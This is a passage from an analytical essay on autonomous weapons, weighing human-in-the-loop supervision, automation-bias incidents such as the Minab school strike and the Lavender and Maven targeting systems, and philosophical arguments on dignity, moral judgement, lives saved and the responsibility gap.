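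Levels 1 to 3 put a human in the loop, level 4 puts one on the loop, and level 5 leaves humans out of the loop. Sharkey rejects level 3 even though it has a human in the loop.

Sharkey bases his argument on the difference between slow, deliberate reasoning and the fast, automatic kind that people use to ride a bicycle. When people reason automatically, they suppress doubt, favour whatever answer someone suggests and ignore missing evidence. They also invent intentions. They may think that people loading muck rakes onto a truck are loading rifles, or that a man shooting at a wolf to protect his goats is a fighter. He thinks that a request to approve one target encourages automatic reasoning, and that a countdown makes it almost certain. A countdown also reverses the legal presumption in favour of civilians, because the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects.

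The psychology is a sound enough warning, but the verdicts are too rigid. An operator at level 3 with five minutes and a second camera may supervise better than one at level 2 who has a minute to pick from a list of 50. "Limited time" at level 4 could mean half a second or half an hour. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reworded that level as supervision by a human who can override the program's choices and abort the attack, without mentioning a time limit.

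Sharkey's guidelines end with a list of conditions that is more useful than the levels. The commander should know the situation in the target area when the attack starts, be able to notice changes, take an active part, have time to deliberate, and have a quick way to abort. But he asks for "full" awareness, which an artillery crew firing at map coordinates seldom has. Taken literally, his standard would rule out much ordinary warfare as well as autonomous weapons.

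### Trusting the machine and overruling it

Human control can fail badly even when no software is recommending a decision. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling northern Iraq came across two helicopters that didn't return the correct electronic signal for friendly aircraft. The pilots flew past to inspect them, identified them as Iraqi Hinds and shot them down. The helicopters were US Army Black Hawks, and all 26 people aboard died. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks that made them look more like Hinds, and nobody had told the pilots to expect friendly helicopters there. The crew of a radar plane supervising the area had tracked the Black Hawks earlier but didn't intervene.

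The pilots could see the target, had time for a visual pass and fully controlled their weapons. They lacked the one fact that would have saved the helicopters, although people listening on the radio could have supplied it. Software that compared the helicopters' position with the day's flight plans might have prevented the attack.

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of a person who prevented a disaster by catching a machine's mistake. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov, the duty officer, judged that the alarm was false and did not report an attack. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches. According to the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, an article on how people could regain control of autonomous weapons, the computer had rated the data as highly reliable, and Petrov could lawfully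 have passed the warning up the chain of command.

Petrov had knowledge the computer lacked. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He also had minutes to think. His doubt also makes statistical sense. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given day was one in 100,000, and the system raised a false alarm on one day in 1,000. About one alarm in 100 would then be real, however high the computer's confidence rating.

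Overruling a machine can be a mistake. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Unlike Petrov, who had independent evidence against the machine's output, the crew acted on a fear that the machine's data contradicted.

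During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the aircraft didn't return a friendly signal. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because crews habitually defaulted to the automated settings.

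The demand for a fast veto, which Sharkey blames, explains only part of the Tornado case. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, more than five times the 11 seconds in the budget above. But they lacked a wider picture of the airspace because the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, and their training had focused more on recognising threats than on spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

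A supervisor also needs the authority to disagree. The Lieber article warns that people will hesitate to override a machine for fear that their own judgement is wrong, and that better machines will make them more hesitant. It recommends that armies encourage intervention when circumstances call for it, but punish people for harmful interventions that were not justified at the time. That is defensible as law, but an operator who expects an inquiry after overriding the machine, and none after agreeing with it, has a strong incentive to agree.

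### Reviewing a list of targets

When software produces hundreds of targets, reviewers may have the authority to reject each one but no practical way to judge it. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call reported on Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark suspected militants. An intelligence officer told them he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the main check was whether the target was a man. The army said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

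The claim remains in dispute. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the account of reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong, and that the errors reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security site, treats Lavender as a case where review existed "in name".

If the 20-second account is right, what the reviewers checked is as worrying as how little time they spent. Confirming that a target is male catches cases where the software marked a woman, but not cases where it marked a civilian man who has a fighter's name or old phone. A proper review was also more feasible than the 20-second figure suggests. Lavender reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 6,200 hours, or about 12 days for 50 reviewers working ten hours a day.

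The Cipher Brief article describes a dilemma. If the reviewer repeats the machine's analysis, the machine saves no time, and if not, the reviewer adds little safety. The worst outcome is a reviewer who slows the system down and approves everything anyway. The dilemma is real when the reviewer has only the machine's data, but weaker when the reviewer checks one thing the machine didn't have, such as a satellite picture from this week.

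The American attack on a school in the Iranian town of Minab shows how valuable such a check could be. On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children. The details of the targeting could still change, because the fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. The Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said that officials intended to keep it back until after the elections.

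According to these officials, a military database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. By 2017, the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the neighbouring base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site under its old classification into Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from more than 150 sources and helps commanders plan strikes. The site became a recommended target for the first day.

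People then reviewed it. The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that humans kept final authority over what to attack, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that no available reporting shows an AI system choosing the school by itself. Reviewers traditionally include intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If six such groups each caught 60% of errors independently, only about 0.4% of errors (0.4⁶) would get past all of them. But the reviews weren't independent if everyone relied on the same database entry. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

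Officers had a way to check. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike*, citing the New York Times, explains that intelligence officers are expected to consult newer satellite imagery before a strike when a target's file is old. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays another New York Times account, according to which the pictures they used were about seven years old and did not show the school. That would date them to around 2019, when the walls and the pitch were already there, so either the age is wrong or somebody failed to recognise what the pictures showed.

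Planners also had little time. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and planners used Maven to make lists in minutes instead of the hours it had once taken. Some staff expected Maven to flag stale information, though the officials couldn't explain why. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The specialists assigned to look for civilians never reviewed the site, partly because the Pentagon had cut their team at the responsible command from ten people to one.

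Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that they have already caught some. Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms of this kind, but she also asked who would notice when the alarm failed, and that question applies here too. Staff who already expected Maven to find old data may now check for it even less.

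### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Driverless-taxi companies have moved away from the arrangement that failed in Tempe. Waymo, the largest American operator, runs most of its service with nobody at the wheel and no one watching each car continuously. When a car encounters something confusing, such as a lane closure with contradictory signs, its software sends a question to a remote worker, who looks through the car's cameras and answers or suggests a path. According to Waymo, the software remains in control of the car and can reject the worker's suggestion.

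Under this division of work, the car handles emergencies itself, because a person a thousand miles away could not respond in time, and refers puzzling situations to that person, since it can usually slow down or stop until the answer arrives. Each question gives the worker something to look at, so they don't have to sit through hours in which nothing happens. The arrangement depends, however, on the software detecting when it cannot interpret a situation, and Uber's test car did not turn that difficulty into a warning until far too late.

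A small staff can support many cars this way. In early 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. If each car sends a request every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds, the whole fleet keeps only 12 or 13 assistants busy. But if a single event makes 500 cars each send a request every two minutes, those cars alone need 125 assistants.

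In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm this, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer. Cars waiting for a reply blocked traffic.

Remote workers also make mistakes. In January 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco stopped and requested remote assistance. A worker wrongly cleared it to enter a junction on a red light, when waiting would have been safer, and a moped rider fell while trying to avoid the car.

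## Whether a machine may decide to kill a person

Most of the reasons given so far for supervision concern mistakes that a person might catch. Suppose an army has a drone that makes mistakes no more often than a good soldier. Anyone who still objects to it must object to a machine making the choice.

Comparing two hypothetical strikes makes the question more precise. An enemy soldier in uniform is carrying mortar shells along a ditch near the farm. In the first strike, a soldier watches him through a drone's camera, concludes that he is a lawful target and sends the drone down. In the second, an officer has marked the valley on a map and switched the drone on, and its software selects the man using the same images and scout's report that the soldier had. Both strikes kill him instantly and harm nobody else, and he never learns who or what chose him.

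Skerker, Purves and Jenkins note in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that many people find killing by machine grotesque, but that critics have struggled to explain why it should make a significant moral difference. A speaker in *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) traced the horror to machines having their own ideas about whom to harm, humans being absent from the decision, and machines having too little information to be accurate. The drone at the ditch has the same information as the soldier, so its strike could be worse than the soldier's only because a machine chooses whom to harm or because no human takes part in the decision.

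### Dignity

The objection that killing by machine violates human dignity has several versions. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, gave it a legal form. A philosopher and co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, he argued in roughly these steps:

1. Killing a person is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary.
2. A killing is arbitrary unless a human has considered, in that particular case, whether it is justified.
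3. An automated process can't do this, and nobody can delegate the duty to it, because it isn't a responsible agent.
4. So it is illegitimate to let an automated process start a killing by itself, however accurate it is.

"Arbitrary" normally means "without good grounds". In that sense, the drone's killing is no more arbitrary than the soldier's, because both have exactly the same grounds. If the word instead means "without human judgement", step 2 is true by definition, but people who don't already oppose killing by machine have no reason to accept step 1.

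Asaro could reply that grounds need interpreting. He points to the ICRC's guidance on when a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be meant to help one side against the other. Applying those conditions requires understanding people's intentions and circumstances. This is a good argument about hard cases, but a uniformed soldier carrying shells isn't one, and the imagined drone handles hard cases as well as a good soldier would.

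Asaro also holds that justice itself can't be automated, because people must be able to question a rule and whether it fits their case. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, disagrees and defends delegating even the making and enforcement of law to machines. He writes in his subtitle that the values of the rule of law "require" this. The idea has some appeal, since a machine could apply a rule the same way regardless of people's moods. But the man in the ditch can't question anything, whether a person or a machine decides to strike him, so due process doesn't explain why the machine's strike would be worse.

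Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, put more weight on what a killing should cost the people who order it. Christof Heyns was the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, and his argument was roughly this:

1. For every life taken in war, a human somewhere has to make the decision and take its cost upon themselves.
2. Machines "lack morality and mortality", so they can't do this.
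3. If a machine chooses whom to kill, nobody does it.
4. So machines should not have that power, even if they would save lives overall.

Presenting the report, he said that taking any life deserves "as a minimum some deliberation", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. Human Rights Watch focuses more on the victim, objecting that machines would kill without being able to understand or respect the value of a life, and that their algorithms reduce people to data points.

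An artillery shell can't understand the value of a life either, and gunners who shell a hillside may never think about any particular man on it. A defender of the dignity argument can answer that the gunners at least chose the hillside, whereas the officer who switched on the drone chose only a valley and left the rest to software. The difference is real but one of degree. An officer who orders a two-hour barrage of a wood may know less about whom it will kill than an officer who sends a drone to kill the next man who carries shells along a certain ditch.

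Mines make a better comparison, because the victim sets them off and no human chooses the moment. Asaro calls them precursors of autonomous weapons, and Heyns wrote that states banned landmines partly because machines should not have power over life and death. Elsewhere in the same report, he attributes the ban to the indiscriminate harm mines do to civilians. A drone as careful as a good soldier would not cause such harm, so the ban on mines is weak evidence that states already accept the dignity argument.

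*Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Amanda Sharkey, 2018) reviews these claims and the criticisms of them. It concludes that autonomous weapons conflict with dignity in several ways but are not unique in this, and that opponents would be wiser not to rely on dignity alone.

Human soldiers don't always think much about the people they kill. The soldier watching the ditch may have considered only the uniform and the shells before deciding to fire. The law of war lets soldiers kill an enemy soldier because he belongs to the enemy's forces, even if he is asleep. Police may generally kill only to stop a serious threat to life, so they have to judge what the individual is doing. That makes the dignity argument stronger for policing, and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Heyns calling the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an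 "affront to human dignity".

Asaro accepts part of this. He requires a decision-maker with enough time, training and information, and he says that someone who merely approves a stream of targets may be "no better than an automaton". By his argument, it is also wrong for a person to approve a strike after a few seconds' glance. This is consistent, but it means the problem is the absence of thought, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

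Skerker and his co-authors argue that an autonomous drone wrongs a soldier in a way that shelling doesn't. In their view, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human soldiers, who can't pass the privilege of attacking them on to a machine. The man in the ditch would then have a complaint against an army that used the drone, but not against one that shelled him. But many soldiers are conscripts who never agreed to give up that right. If the agreement is hypothetical, its terms need a separate defence, and it is hard to see why they would allow an army to kill soldiers by firing shells blindly into a wood but forbid it to kill them with a drone that selects its targets carefully.

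It is also unclear who does the killing. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that using autonomous weapons fails to respect the enemy's humanity, but admits that the strongest form of the argument requires the robot itself to be the killer. If the robot is only a means by which the officer kills, he thinks convention largely determines what respect requires. Leaving enemy dead unburied, for example, is an insult because of what people take it to mean. Heyns reported that people compared killing by robot to exterminating vermin, so an army that kills this way arguably does insult its victims. But conventions change, and this objection would lose much of its force if people came to regard a machine's choice as an ordinary part of war.

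The most common reply to Heyns is that victims care more about surviving than about who decides to kill them. This applies to the farmer in the next field, who may well prefer whichever attacker is less likely to mistake him for a soldier, but not to the soldier himself, who dies in both strikes. If the machine is less likely to make that mistake, Heyns's position would expose the farmer to extra risk so that a human can decide whether to kill the soldier. Heyns explicitly accepted this, calling the wrongness of killing by machine an "overriding consideration". His report gives reasons to think the machine's strike lacks something, but much less support for the claim that no number of lives could outweigh that lack.

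### Judgement that no rule captures

Even if the dead man has no complaint, there may be something wrong with how an army reached the decision to kill him. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted an objection that engineers couldn't remove. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), they thought that earlier objections depended too much on the shortcomings of particular machines. They proposed two of their own, the first of which concerns moral judgement:

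1. Deciding well whom to kill takes moral judgement.
2. No set of rules, however long, captures moral judgement.
3. A machine can only follow rules.
4. So a machine can't decide well whom to kill.

One could deny step 1 for easy cases, such as the man in the ditch, but someone still has to recognise which cases are easy. A utilitarian might deny step 2 and offer one rule, to do whatever produces the most happiness. But John Stuart Mill, himself a utilitarian, wrote that rules of conduct can't be made free of exceptions. Applying any rule to a battlefield also takes judgement.

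Changes in technology have weakened step 3 the most. It applied well to the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed in the 2000s, a program that would check each planned attack against written rules and block the forbidden ones. Neural networks learn from examples instead, and one trained on the decisions of thousands of commanders might predict what a good commander would do in a new case without anyone stating the rule. Whether its predictions would be good enough is a technical question.

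Wood and Rebera (2026) defend a newer version of the argument in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They call a system opaque if its users, and perhaps its developers, cannot follow how it gets from input to output. They think that experienced people notice what matters in a situation in a way that nobody can turn into rules, since otherwise engineers could have programmed it and probably would have. This inference is hasty because, as just noted, a machine may learn a skill that nobody can write down.

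Their stronger point is that designers can't train a system on every fact that might bear on whether to kill. They cite "naked soldier" cases, in which a lawful target is doing something ordinary, such as bathing or enjoying the sunshine. George Orwell described one from the Spanish Civil War. He chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, partly because the man seemed too much like himself.

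If the man in the ditch has put down his shells and is washing his feet, a soldier might let him go, while the drone would probably attack. The attack would be lawful, so the drone would score as well as the soldier on a test that counts unlawful killings. An army could therefore show that its machine makes no more mistakes than a good soldier and still lose whatever mercy soldiers show beyond what the law requires. Heyns similarly warned against replacing soldiers with machines built only to meet the minimum standard.

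Nobody seems to have counted how often soldiers show this kind of mercy. Soldiers also harm people the rules protect, out of revenge or panic. An officer might regard mercy as a fault, since the spared man may fire his mortar the next day. Wood and Rebera take no position on whether killing a naked soldier is permissible. Their example is good evidence that machines can miss something morally important, but it doesn't show that human armies are kinder on balance.

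### Killing for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues' other argument allows that the machine might choose perfectly. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short paper in the journal Res Publica that responds to them, describes it as covering even weapons whose moral decisions are just as good as those of humans. The steps are:

1. There is a strong moral reason against killing unless whoever kills does so for the right reasons.
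2. A machine can't act for reasons, because it has no beliefs or similar attitudes.
3. So there is a strong moral reason against letting a machine choose whom to kill.

To support step 1, they imagine a racist who joins the army because he longs to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group. He obeys every rule and shoots only lawful targets, yet his killings still seem wrong in some way. They also imagine a sociopath who follows the rules but is not moved at all by moral considerations, which makes him more like the machine.

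An obvious objection is that the racist's motive makes him a bad man but doesn't make the shot wrong, since the man in the ditch is a lawful target whether or not the soldier hates him. We may also be uneasy because we fear what a racist or a sociopath would do with nobody watching, a fear the example is meant to remove but doesn't. Purves and colleagues answer that a state that knowingly filled its army with sociopaths would be doing something worse than failing to screen out a few, and that buying autonomous weapons is similar to filling the army this way. Their answer makes step 1 more plausible when applied to government policy than to a single shot.

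Step 2 raises a dilemma about who kills. Wood and Rebera deny that machines decide, choose or act, and say instead that they "execute processes". *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) similarly claims that such weapons "inherit their goals from us" and can malfunction but can't commit war crimes. If so, the drone is no more a killer than a bullet is. The officer did the killing and had a good reason, which was to stop the mortar fire. If the machine is instead an agent capable of killing someone, it is less obvious that it has no reasons.

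The best way out of the dilemma is to ask how specific the officer's reasons were. An officer can have a reason for the mission without having one for killing this particular man. Compare two orders:

- Attack anyone in enemy uniform who carries shells along this ditch in the next ten minutes.
- Attack enemy fighters anywhere in this valley during the coming week.

The officer who gives the ten-minute order has a reason that applies to the man in the ditch almost as well as the soldier's did. With the week-long order, the officer knows nothing about the man, who dies because software put him in a category. An officer could give a human platoon the same broad order, but its members would have their own reasons for each shot. So the argument is weak against a tightly limited drone and stronger against one that roams. This argument and the need to judge proportionality in advance support the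 same limits on time and area.

Purves and colleagues acknowledge that their argument also has an odd consequence. They imagine a landmine smart enough to explode only under enemy soldiers. Their objection applies to this mine but not to an ordinary one, because the smart mine would select its targets without having reasons. They avoid an absurd result by allowing other considerations to outweigh the objection, and sparing civilians is a strong one. Unlike Heyns, they could accept a machine that kills far fewer people by mistake.

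Wood and Rebera would shift human judgement to the decision to delegate tasks to a machine. They treat judgement as a resource that fatigue and overload use up. In their view, a commander should normally avoid opaque systems but may hand some tasks to them if she would otherwise be too exhausted to decide the rest properly. That is sensible, but she is most likely to need the machine when she is least able to judge how much to trust it. They also want commanders to know their own limits, which is difficult when under attack on several fronts.

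### Lives saved

Supporters of autonomous weapons think that the machine's strike could be the better one, because soldiers make so many mistakes. In outline, they argue:

1. Soldiers kill some people wrongly, through fear, anger or error.
2. A machine could do the same job with fewer wrongful deaths.
3. An army with two ways of achieving a legitimate aim should use the one that wrongly kills fewer people, unless a stronger reason forbids it.
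4. So the army may use the machine, and perhaps must.

Few people deny step 1. Arkin relied mainly on a 2006 survey of troops in Iraq by the US Army's medical command, in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls the numbers of war crimes that American troops admitted or saw "staggering", and says that Arkin's machine would only have to do better than the average soldier. A machine also has no instinct for self-preservation, so, as Heyns granted, it could approach a suspicious person and "shoot second", where a frightened soldier might fire at once. Missy Cummings thought that armies would have a duty to use machines proven better than people. She writes in Technology and Society that one investigation of the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown counted 130 human errors behind it.

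However, the survey is a poor guide to the two strikes. Most of the mistreatment in that tenth was kicking or hitting civilians or damaging their property, which is little help in estimating how often a soldier watching a drone's camera picks the wrong man. Asaro argues that remote control already removes much of the danger that makes soldiers panic. The machine therefore has to outperform a fairly calm operator in a distant room, which is a higher standard than outperforming the average soldier in a hostile street.

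Asaro also points out that an army could use a superior machine as an adviser. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks a soldier alone would wrongly kill 30 people, the machine alone 20, and a soldier with the machine's advice 12. Step 3 then favours the soldier with the adviser. This is the best reply to step 2, but it depends on the assumed figure of 12. A person who has only the machine's image and a few seconds to decide may stop hardly any of its errors while rejecting valid targets. In that case, the choice may be between the machine alone and the soldier alone.

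Greater accuracy does not correct every kind of human error. In May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. Cummings reports that the intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away, and that faulty maps and a flawed review process led to the mistake. The satellite-guided bomb hit the location people had programmed it to hit. A machine relying on the same maps could have made the same mistake, so an estimate of the lives it would save should count only the errors it would avoid.

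Nobody can currently show that step 2 is true for machines that hunt people. Armies lack the trials that would prove it, and critics have no figures showing the opposite. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues more broadly that moral cases for these weapons too often rest on an idealised picture of their use. It also argues that killing through such systems dehumanises both their users and their targets, because following authorised routines weakens the users' moral restraint. If that is right, an army whose drones make fewer errors might still order more unjustified attacks.

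If step 2 did turn out to be true, one would still have to weigh the lives saved against any wrong in being killed by a machine. Suppose again that the soldier alone wrongly kills 30 people in 1,000 attacks and the machine 20, that no adviser is possible, and that each attack kills one person. Let *d* be the extra wrong of each death by machine, measured in wrongful killings. Using the machine prevents 10 wrongful killings at a cost of 1,000 × *d*, so it is better only if

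1,000 × *d* < 10, which means *d* < 1/100.

Even a small wrong can therefore outweigh a modest gain in accuracy, because the wrong applies to every death and the gain to only a few. If the machine prevented 25 of the 30 wrongful killings, the limit would rise to 1/40. Heyns would refuse to put any number on *d*. But the ten people who would die so that a human could make the choice have dignity too, and he doesn't explain why theirs should count for less.

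Bradley Strawser, a co-author of the 2015 paper, argued in 2010 that armies fighting a just war should use remotely piloted drones to protect their own soldiers. His Principle of Unnecessary Risk holds, roughly, that nobody should order others into lethal danger if a safer means would achieve the same good end without injustice or making the world worse. In 2015 he and his co-authors noted that a similar argument would support autonomous weapons, but they gave their own reasons against such weapons. The drone operator in the first strike is already out of danger, so the principle supports replacing the operator with a machine mainly where jamming would force the operator to move closer to the front.

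### Wars that are easier to start

The comparison of deaths per attack assumes that both armies would make the same number of attacks. Heyns doubted this. People hesitate to go to war because they fear being killed, losing relatives and having to kill, and machines could weaken all of these fears. If the public would never support sending troops, the real alternative to drones may be to use no force, however humane drones may look compared with troops. Total deaths could then rise even if each war killed fewer people.

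If machines reduce the deaths in each war by a fraction *r* but wars become *f* times as frequent, total deaths change by a factor of *f* × (1 − *r*). The total rises once *f* exceeds 1/(1 − *r*).

| Reduction in deaths per war | Total deaths rise if wars increase by more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

The same calculation applies to attacks within a war. A machine that kills a third fewer civilians per attack does not reduce total civilian deaths if its low cost leads the army to attack 50% more often.

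There is little evidence about how much more often states would fight if they had autonomous weapons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that studies suggest countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems instead of troops, but it is a review of other people's findings, and no state has yet fought a war mostly with such weapons. Heyns also argued from history, noting that leaders who had made the central decisions of the world wars went on to found the United Nations, and that nearly 70 years had passed without another global war. But nuclear weapons also existed during those years, and they give leaders a different reason for restraint.

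Machines could also prevent wars by helping a small country deter invasion. Some wars are worth fighting, so making war easier isn't always bad.

Heyns considered the objection that his reasoning would also require states to avoid smart bombs and high-altitude bombing, since these reduce the attacker's losses too. He replied that lowering the risk to soldiers is different from removing it, at which point war becomes one-sided killing. That may be a good argument against riskless war, but it doesn't distinguish a strike in which a soldier chooses the target through a camera from one in which an officer leaves the choice to software, because the soldier may be as safe as the officer. A ban on machines that choose their own targets would still allow remotely operated strikes, so most of the political temptation to use force would remain. Autonomy adds to that temptation mainly by letting a few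 people launch far more attacks than they could supervise.

### Missiles, radars and tanks

If the drone attacked an incoming missile instead of a man, most of these objections would disappear. A missile has no dignity, and destroying it kills nobody whose death needed considering or who could have been shown mercy. The argument from lives saved would still apply and would support using the machine, especially as Cummings estimates that even a person paying perfect attention takes about half a second to react after seeing a problem. The critics largely agree. Asaro suggested that a treaty might exempt anti-missile defences, and Wood and Rebera allow a commander to hand over the whole process of attacking incoming missiles and drones. *Robots and Respect* objects to killing by machine but concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have admitted.

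Objects with people inside, such as vehicles, are a harder case. Asaro's central principle is that nobody may take human lives without "an informed and considered human decision regarding those lives", and this applies to people inside a vehicle too. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people directly would not cover weapons that target the vehicle.

| Target | Who dies if the machine is right | Asaro's principle requires a human decision | A ban on targeting people directly applies |
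|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Nobody, barring falling debris | No | No |
| Radar station | Anyone working there | Yes, if it has a crew | No |
| Tank | Probably its crew | Yes | No |
| Soldier in a ditch | The soldier | Yes | Yes |

One could defend the ICRC's line by saying that a tank's crew can climb out and walk away. They would then no longer be part of the software's target, though the explosion could still kill them if they stayed close. The man in the ditch is himself the target, so he has to hope that the machine recognises his surrender. States drew a similar line in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which doesn't ban mines designed to be set off by vehicles.

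That defence does not cover crew members who are still inside when the drone arrives. A machine has chosen when they die, and if the officer's order covered the whole valley for a week, nobody has considered whether those particular people should die. If the lack of a human decision makes the strike at the ditch wrong, it makes this strike wrong too. Someone who wants to let machines attack tanks but not people therefore needs another reason, such as the greater risk of mistaking a civilian for a fighter or the special contempt that many people see in a machine built to hunt humans.

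## Responsibility and meaningful human control

Suppose a drone's software chooses a tank as its target, and the drone dives on it while the crew are on the hull waving a white shirt. A soldier who knowingly fired on them could stand trial for a war crime, but software can't.

### Nobody to blame

The best-known argument that this makes autonomous weapons unethical comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. It runs roughly like this:

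1. An army fights justly only if someone is justly answerable for the deaths it causes.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills, the candidates are the people who designed or programmed it, the commander who ordered its use, and the machine.
3. None of them can fairly take the blame.
4. So it is wrong to send such weapons to war.

Programmers build an autonomous weapon to make its own choices, so an unexpected choice doesn't prove that they did their work badly. The commander seems a better candidate to hold responsible, since commanders already answer for shells that land in the wrong place. But the more a weapon selects its own targets, the less its commander determines what it does. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Sparrow's objection that commanders would sometimes take all the blame for "actions over which they had no control".

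Finally, Sparrow rules out holding the machine responsible because nobody can punish it. Engineers could erase the drone's software, but that is no more a punishment than scrapping a car after a crash. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the whole argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Others call the problem the responsibility gap.

The first step is too strong. If a freak gust carries a shell into a farmhouse, nobody may be to blame, yet few people would conclude that artillery is unjust. A more defensible version is that an army shouldn't use a weapon that does things a soldier would be tried for if nobody will be held responsible for them.

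The third step requires a machine independent enough that the people around it are excused, but not so independent that it can be blamed itself. Today's drones hardly fit that description, but the argument also works for an unpredictable machine, which causes much the same problem. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that commanders can foresee what a weapon will do only if the battlefield resembles the one they had in mind. If a drone makes a bizarre error in a crowded, fast-changing place, its commander can plausibly claim that nobody could have expected it, and the manufacturer, programmers and testers can each claim that they played only a small part.

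### Command, negligence and the state

Schulzke replies in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can solve the problem. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are already criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them.

The doctrine of command responsibility assumes a subordinate who commits a crime, which a drone can't do. Even if lawmakers extended the doctrine to machines, it would suit a second wrongful strike better than the first, because a commander whose drone has already attacked one surrendering crew has had a warning.

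Negligence covers more of the first strikes. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, imagines a commander who orders a drone to attack a man in his thirties wearing a blue hat within a small marked area, and the drone kills a civilian. If many men there fitted the description, DiNapoli would mainly blame the commander and the intelligence staff. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the fault may lie with its designers and testers. If it could never tell the two colours apart and nobody had told the commander, the fault may lie with whoever trained its users.

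Looking for someone who was careless is a sensible way to find a culprit, but Amoroso and Tamburrini note that international criminal law requires intent or knowledge, and a careless tester may have had neither. It is also possible that nobody was careless. Suppose testers establish that a drone makes one wrongful attack in 1,000, the army accepts that rate, and everyone follows the rules. Over 10,000 attacks, the army should expect about ten wrongful ones, and the chance of none is less than one in 20,000. Whoever accepted the rate is responsible for a policy that was almost certain to kill people wrongly. That answers much of Sparrow's argument, but it makes nobody responsible for a particular death in the way a soldier who shot a surrendering man would be.

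*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that someone agree in advance to take the blame, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. A general who had agreed to this would have a strong reason to refuse an unreliable weapon. It seems fair that the general should resign after a massacre, but imprisoning someone who had taken every precaution would be the injustice Sparrow objected to.

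The state could also pay for all the harm its autonomous weapons do to civilians, whether or not anyone was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject this as a substitute for criminal trials because compensation and punishment have different purposes. A payment may help a family rebuild its house, but it doesn't condemn anyone for the killing or deter other officers. They are right that one can't replace the other, but payments would still help families who would otherwise get neither compensation nor a trial.

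### Tracking and tracing

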